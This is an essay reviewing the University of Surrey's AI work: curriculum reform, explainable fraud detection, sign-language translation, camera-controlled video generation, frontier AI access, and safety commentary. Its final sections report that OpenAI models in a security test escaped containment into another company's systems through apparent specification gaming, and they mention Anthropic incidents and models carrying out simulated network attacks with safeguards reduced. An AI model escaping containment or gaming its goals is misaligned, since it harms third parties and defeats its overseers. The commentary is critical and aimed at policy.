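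Surrey told Times Higher Education that its redesign was a first for the sector. Two months earlier, *Southampton leads the way with introduction of artificial intelligence skills* (University of Southampton, 2026) had said that Southampton would be the first in the UK to introduce essential AI training for undergraduates. Both claims could be true, because the plans differ somewhat. Southampton starts all its undergraduates on a course in AI skills, ethics and creativity before they turn to their own subjects, whereas Bautz didn't want a single generic module and Surrey's plan includes postgraduates.

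The reform fits the aims of the institute, whose members may have advised on it, but the university presents it as a university-wide policy under Bautz. According to its *Policy and guidance*, the university developed the framework behind the policy with the Students' Union.

Universities UK, which represents the country's universities, called for AI teaching in all courses. By September, the University of Surrey had responded in *Surrey leads on AI in every degree* (2026) that it had "already done it". The university's descriptions of how much AI it teaches differ. In its guidance for current students, it says it has integrated AI into "every module", but in *AI skills* it promises people applying to start in 2026 "at least one module" in each course, which a student could finish in a single term.

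## Research and public comment on trust and safety

Hilton says people should be able to find out why a computer made a decision about them. The Surrey study closest to that aim is about card fraud. In the university's press release on the study, *Are we trusting AI too much?*, Gould (2025) warned of unexplained decisions in banking, healthcare and crime detection.

In *Real-World Efficacy of Explainable Artificial Intelligence using the SAGE Framework*, Mill, Garn and Turner (2024) asked how to explain a fraud alert to suit the person who has to deal with it. About 0.01% of card transactions are fraudulent, according to Gould, so a program that approved every payment would be right 99.99% of the time without catching any fraud. Better programs catch the fraud but can't adequately explain what was wrong with the payment.

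The researchers combined two independent real-world sources into a realistic fraud case, then worked through the setting, audience, goals and ethics of the explanation, which give SAGE its name. For example, an investigator with a long queue of alerts needs a different explanation from a customer whose card has just failed in a shop. This exposed gaps in existing explanation methods, and the resulting explanation met the real-world requirements more accurately than established models did.

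However, Mill and colleagues assessed the explanation by calculating its properties. They did not test whether it helped fraud investigators make better decisions, which is a significant limitation for a study about what users need. A team including Ameet Talwalkar and Rayid Ghani of Carnegie Mellon University ran a more realistic test on online shopping fraud in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2024), and found no evidence that the explanations they tested helped. They suggested designing explanations for particular uses, which is roughly what SAGE is for, but their result also shows why SAGE needs a trial with users.

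It is doubtful whether this study is the institute's work. It appears in the institute's news list, but Gould credits the university and doesn't mention the institute. Mill, Garn and colleagues gave Surrey Business School as their address in an earlier paper on the same subject, *Opportunities in Real Time Fraud Detection* (2023).

Wolfgang Garn has since applied the idea to optimisation software, which searches for the best plan within set limits. With Mehrdad Amirghasemi of the University of Wollongong, he used machine learning to analyse the software's plans and flag fragile or risky ones before anyone acts on them. *We trust AI with life and death decisions*, from the research news service AlphaGalileo, describes this as an addition to existing software rather than a replacement. According to the University of Surrey's piece of the same title, the system might explain that a delivery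 plan included too many heavy items. Garn expects such explanations to help companies satisfy regulators.

### Sign language between Deaf people

The institute is more clearly connected to a sign language project announced in January 2026, since the university's press release describes the institute. Richard Bowden, who works on AI and computer vision at Surrey, leads the five-year project with researchers in Britain and Japan. They want to translate in real time between British Sign Language (BSL), Japanese Sign Language, English and Japanese, partly through augmented reality, which adds computer images to what a person sees.

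About 151,000 people in the UK use BSL, including 21,000 deaf people who use it as their main language, according to RNID (2025). They face barriers in education, work, health care and public transport.

Most AI research on sign language has used video of interpreters signing to a camera, Bowden said in Slator's *A Research Collab to Use Non-Mediated Sign Language for AI Training*. Deaf people normally sign in conversation, where they take turns, show that they are following, sort out misunderstandings and track where the other person is looking. An interpreter on television does little of this because nobody is signing back. Interpreters also work under the constraints of live broadcasting, which change how they sign, according to SignGPT, a related project.

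Researchers used television interpreters because a translation system learns from signing matched with text, and television programmes already have a soundtrack or subtitles. When two friends chat in BSL, there is no text, so somebody has to write the translation. Linguists have recorded such conversations, but AI researchers have barely used them, according to Mayumi Bono of Japan's National Institute of Informatics, quoted in the University of Surrey's *Sign language AI to focus on real Deaf conversations*.

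The project has about £3.5 million from UKRI and the Japan Science and Technology Agency for work from 2026 to 2031. Its team of Deaf and hearing researchers includes specialists in linguistics and Deaf studies. Kearsy Cormier of University College London, who is also part of SignGPT, told the University of Surrey that the SignGPT collaboration should help Deaf researchers lead the field in future.

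This is a good example of people-centred research, because the way Deaf people use their languages determines what data the team collects. But there are no results yet, and people discuss private matters in natural conversation. Blurring their faces would remove facial expressions that are part of the language. The industrial partners, NHK Enterprises and the Surrey start-up Signapse, also have an interest in turning the research into products, perhaps before Deaf users think it is good enough.

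### Getting a generated camera to turn left

In September 2026, Surrey and NVIDIA announced a video method in which a slow model trains a fast one. The work began with the problem that the slow model usually has access to later frames and camera commands.

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, who call the slow model the teacher and the fast one the student, changed the training as follows:

1. The student produces a video in order, using only the earlier frames and the camera commands given so far.
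2. The researchers add noise to each frame. The teacher estimates how to change the noisy frame to make it more like good video, using no later frames or commands.
3. Another network makes the same kind of estimate for the video the student currently produces. The difference between the two estimates determines how to adjust the student.

They also gave the teacher the exact frames the student had produced before the one being assessed. On its own, this lowered the overall score on short videos from 88.33 to 87.25, probably because the student's mistakes early in training distorted the teacher's estimates. Adding a little noise to these frames raised the score to 88.46. The basic step of withholding future frames from the teacher brought by far the largest improvement, from 82.65 to 88.33.

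The effect on camera control was larger. The figures below are average errors in the camera's direction, in degrees:

| System | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---:|---:|
| Teacher with access to later frames | 5.73 | 7.13 |
| Basic new method, one frame at a time | 1.73 | 2.16 |
| Full new method, one frame at a time | 1.37 | 2.56 |
| Full new method, four frames at a time | 0.86 | 1.27 |
| SANA-WM, the best rival on this measure | 1.21 | 2.05 |

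The four-frame version beat every rival, but it accepts new commands only between blocks of four frames. The version that can respond after every frame was less accurate than SANA-WM at turning the camera. On the hard set, it was also less accurate than the simpler form of the new method.

The researchers used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to compare their videos with those from six other systems. Gemini chose the researchers' videos in 60% to 88% of the 100 comparisons with each system. A 60 to 40 split is close to what chance could produce. The researchers also told Gemini to prioritise the requested motion, which favours a method designed to follow camera commands.

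AlphaGalileo's *Surrey and NVIDIA training fix could let AI-generated scenes respond properly* lists possible uses in games, film production and robot training. Yi-Zhe Song also mentions testing a building's design before construction and training machines for dangerous places. Some of these uses could help people, and it is good for a system to do what its user asks. But the researchers didn't start by asking game players or film crews what they needed, and their main test of how the videos looked used an AI judge. The work seems strong as computer vision research, but apart from giving the user more control, little in it is specifically people-centred.

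### Access to frontier AI

Andrew Rogoyski, the institute's director of partnerships and innovation, has written about frontier models, the most capable AI models. According to Polytechnique Insights, he has run QinetiQ's space division, led cyber security at CGI and worked on the government's National Cyber Security Programme. In August 2026 he and Alan Woodward of the Surrey Centre for Cyber Security published a paper on what countries should do when they depend on AI from abroad.

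RUSI, a British defence think tank, reports in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that on 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. The controls ended on 1 July, according to the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026).

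In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) ask what a country like Britain can do about this, drawing on published evidence about cyber attacks, computing costs and national AI programmes. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI, and the cost of staying at the frontier multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year, so most countries can't expect to build rival systems.

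Their recommendations are more modest. They want sustained investment in talent and basic cyber security. They also want Britain to run AI on systems it controls, include loss of access in national risk registers and procurement terms, and negotiate guarantees directly with other governments. These guarantees might offer little reassurance, since they would depend on the same governments that could cut off access.

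One alternative is an open-weight model, which users can download and run themselves. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, the strongest American models reached step 28.5 on average, while Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, reached step 17. Kimi K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models. The closed models had some safeguards turned off for the test, so this wasn't a comparison of what ordinary customers could use. The results suggest that a country could keep a weaker but still substantial capability if it lost access to American models.

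The paper's argument for basic security is probably its most useful part for a country with limited money. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that in eighteen months the best public models went from almost no progress on a simulated attack to completing more than half of it, at about £65 an attempt. But the attacks documented so far relied on familiar weaknesses such as default passwords and unpatched software. Fixing these would help even if no frontier model were available for defence.

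### Rules, safeguards and "rogue" AI

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal security test had got out of their test environment and into another company's systems. Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*, described the incident as an AI system breaking free and acting on its own. Woodward and Rogoyski object to the word "rogue" because it draws attention away from the people who reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. They want organisations to contain AI better, and regulators to look at how companies deploy models as well as the terms of release.

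Konstantinos Gkoutzis of Imperial College London told the Science Media Centre that this was "specification gaming", in which a system satisfies the stated goal in a way its designers didn't intend. He too blamed the company for failing to contain its test.

This is a fair criticism of OpenAI, but Woodward and Rogoyski go too far when they write that the models did what their operators had instructed. The operators told them to find routes through a computer system, not to break into another company. A model can be dangerous without malice, and if more capable models can find escape routes that their operators missed, containment becomes harder as capability increases, so the two problems aren't really separate.

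Rogoyski and Woodward call for independent scrutiny of how companies train AI in *Anthropic's AI cyber incidents raise questions over how frontier models are trained*, an undated University of Surrey commentary on incidents involving Anthropic's Claude models. They point out that, by Anthropic's account, more than 10% of the training environments had flaws because the company built them faster than it could check them. They welcome international agreement on slowing development, and suggest that a few "braver companies" may have to slow down first.

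Daniel Gardham of the Centre for Cyber Security, like Rogoyski, has commented on AI safety for Surrey. In the University of Surrey's *OpenAI cyber incident highlights need for stronger AI safeguards*, published on 23 July 2026, he called for stronger isolation of models under test, security built in from the start and independent evaluation.

Nishanth Sastry commented in January on Grok, Elon Musk's AI tool, after complaints that people were using it to make sexualised and violent images of real people. In the University of Surrey's *Grok image shutdown shows why AI innovation cannot outpace responsibility* (2026), he supported the approach of Britain's Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to anticipate harm. He added that a company can restrict an online service centrally, but an open-weight model is much harder to control after release.

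Paying users still had access to the image tool, so "shutdown" was too strong a word. Ashley St Clair, a target of the images, told Fortune (2026) that many of the accounts responsible were already verified, so the restriction was "not effective at all". This strengthens Sastry's case for preventing harm in advance.

Rogoyski had earlier commented on the cost of Google's AI Mode, which answers searches with AI-generated text. The University of Surrey listed the commentary, illustrated with his photograph, in May 2025.

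### Parliament and the control of advanced AI

Surrey academics have had some contact with Parliament. In April 2025 the University of Surrey reported on a "Week in Westminster" and included a photograph of John Collomosse and a colleague there. That month it also publicised Ryan Abbott's call for Britain to protect AI-generated works. Neither amounts to giving evidence to a parliamentary committee. Bonnie Buchanan has given formal evidence to legislators, but in the United States and before the institute existed.

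AI safety researchers often work on keeping very capable systems under human control, for example by testing them for dangerous behaviour or training them to follow people's intentions. Rogoyski's work with Woodward addresses this subject through policy analysis. The institute's staff also include Mikolaj Firlej, a lecturer in AI and regulation, a field relevant to who may use such systems and under what conditions.

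Most of the news the institute shares is on other subjects. In early 2026 the University of Surrey listed work on cancer diagnosis and machine translation into Malayalam, and it later added stories about NHS chatbots and zoo animals. Five such lists from 2025 and 2026 contain 44 different items from across the university. Judging by their titles, only Gardham's comment on the OpenAI incident is plainly about highly capable AI escaping human control.
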